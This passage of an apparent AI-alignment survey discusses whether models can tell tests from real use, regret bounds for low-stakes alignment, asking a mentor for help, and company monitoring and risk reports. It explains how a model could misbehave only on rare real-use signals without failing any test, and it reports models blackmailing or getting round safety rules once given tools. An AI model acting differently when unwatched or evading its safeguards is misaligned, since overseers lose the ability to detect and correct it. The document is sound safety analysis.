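Other experiments give mixed results. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports three cases in which training on written refusals carried over to tool calls while the models still made at least 94.9% of their legitimate calls. The same training method didn't transfer cleanly to every model, and the experiment used only one random seed per model. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that followed safety rules in text but developed multi-step ways around those rules once they had tools.

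### Models that can recognize a test

A model can reserve bad behavior for real use only if it can tell real use from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

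An AUROC of 0.89 is not an accuracy of 89%, but it does limit how similar the two sets of transcripts can be. If the AUROC is A, their total variation is at least

1 − √(2(1 − A)),

which is 0.53 for A = 0.89. Suppose the hypothesis class contains the rules "always behave acceptably" and "behave acceptably only if this looks like a test". How often the two rules disagree can then differ by at least 53 percentage points between tests and real use, so half the HΔH-divergence is at least 0.53. The joint error λ is zero, because the first rule is right in both settings. Even so, the bound can't rule out that a model with a perfect test record misbehaves in 53% of real uses.

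A model that followed the second rule would probably mistake some tests for real use and misbehave in them, which its developers could notice. To stay hidden, it needs a sign of real use that almost never appears in tests. Suppose 10% of real uses contain such a sign and the rest look exactly like tests. The AUROC is then only 0.55, yet a model could misbehave in 10% of real uses without failing any test. So the AUROC, whether low or high, doesn't show whether a model could misbehave in real use without being caught in tests.

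The measured scores also depend on how Li and colleagues assembled their transcripts. About 44% of the real conversations involve work as an agent, compared with 24% of the evaluations, so classifying by this feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.60. Every model tested also tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores don't show whether a model would distinguish evaluations from real use unprompted or behave differently as a result.

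The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, is dangerous too. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

### When mistakes are cheap

Regret bounds need no assumption about where the inputs come from, which suggests continued training as a way to handle changing inputs. Paul Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that this would largely work if any small number of decisions mattered little. The model might then behave badly for a while after the inputs change, but developers would retrain it on the new data before the harm added up.

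Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain on its results, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to lose at most order

ρk√T

compared with an aligned model. With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, and ignoring constants, this is 0.1 per decision over 100 million decisions and 0.01 over 10 billion.

In this argument, the value of each decision assumes that the system behaves well from then on. If we replace the aligned model's decisions with the actual ones, one at a time, the total loss splits into one term per decision, and the sum of these terms is a form of regret. For convex losses, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, has regret of order √T. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano expects a similar bound for them but doesn't prove it. The argument also requires an objective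 that values each decision correctly, which Christiano considers the main remaining difficulty.

The argument fails when mistakes are irreversible. If one decision can destroy something worth a billion units, ρ is at least a billion and the bound is vacuous for any realistic T. The argument also fails if a model can prevent its own retraining, a case that Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes. Christiano warns that even when no single decision matters much, things can get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

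### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell dropped the assumption that every mistake is recoverable in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. This is a much stricter goal than a low average loss. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds has only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding it in all of them.

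The agent may ask a mentor what to do in any round. Without further assumptions, every algorithm must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or cause a catastrophe almost certainly. Plaut and colleagues prove a better result under two conditions:

- The mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable online in the usual sense, for example because its Littlestone dimension is finite.
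- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. Roughly, the agent follows an ordinary online learner but asks the mentor for help before taking an action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation. A later paper extends the approach to agents whose actions affect the situations they face next. Under stronger assumptions, Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

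These theorems show that an agent can learn even when some mistakes are irreversible, under demanding conditions. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and the agent becomes no safer than the mentor. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that counts situations as close only if they are similarly dangerous. With many features, few situations are close to one another, so the agent may have to ask a huge number of questions before it can act on its own. The guarantee covers only agents that follow the algorithm, and a model that was hiding its aims would have a reason not to ask.

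A simple version of the idea already helps language models. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues told agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

### Is alignment unpredictable in principle?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, use online learning theory to argue that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a restricted request. They treat a response as a sequence of predictions about which tokens belong in it. The lowest possible limit on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. They cite a proof by Manurangsi and Rubinstein that no algorithm can approximate this dimension in polynomial time, and conclude that attackers can't efficiently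 predict the number of mistakes either.

One weakness of this argument is that worst-case hardness means only that some classes are difficult. The proof constructs such classes from an artificial labeling problem, and doesn't show that the safe responses of a real model form one of them. Another is that the Littlestone dimension describes the best learner against the worst sequence, whereas a user wants to know how often a particular model fails on particular requests. Anyone who can sample the model's answers can estimate that rate without computing the dimension. An attacker doesn't need to compute it either, and can try prompts until one works.

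Their count of mistakes doesn't measure danger either. In their main example, the preferred safe answer is 13 tokens long and has a mistake bound of 13. The model's actual answer, which they also judge safe, corresponds to a bound of 54 because it is longer.

The hardness proof also depends on an assumption that has since been refuted. That assumption, a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Approximating the Littlestone dimension may still be hard, but Manurangsi and Rubinstein's proof no longer shows it.

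### Evidence beyond the theorems

Networks often generalize better than the worst case. On many image benchmarks, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data well, and the advice chats improved behavior in a setting that hardly resembled them. Developers can also reduce the shift. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, behavior in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the training tasks. In another experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

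Companies use several kinds of checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. Monitoring covers real use, so it can catch problems that tests miss. If a model misbehaves in one of 1,000 uses and a monitor blocks 99% of these cases, misbehavior gets through in one of 100,000 uses. But this benefit can disappear if the monitor fails on the same unfamiliar inputs as the model.

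Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm if misalignment appears only in some situations. It also acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

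Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Confidence based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable.
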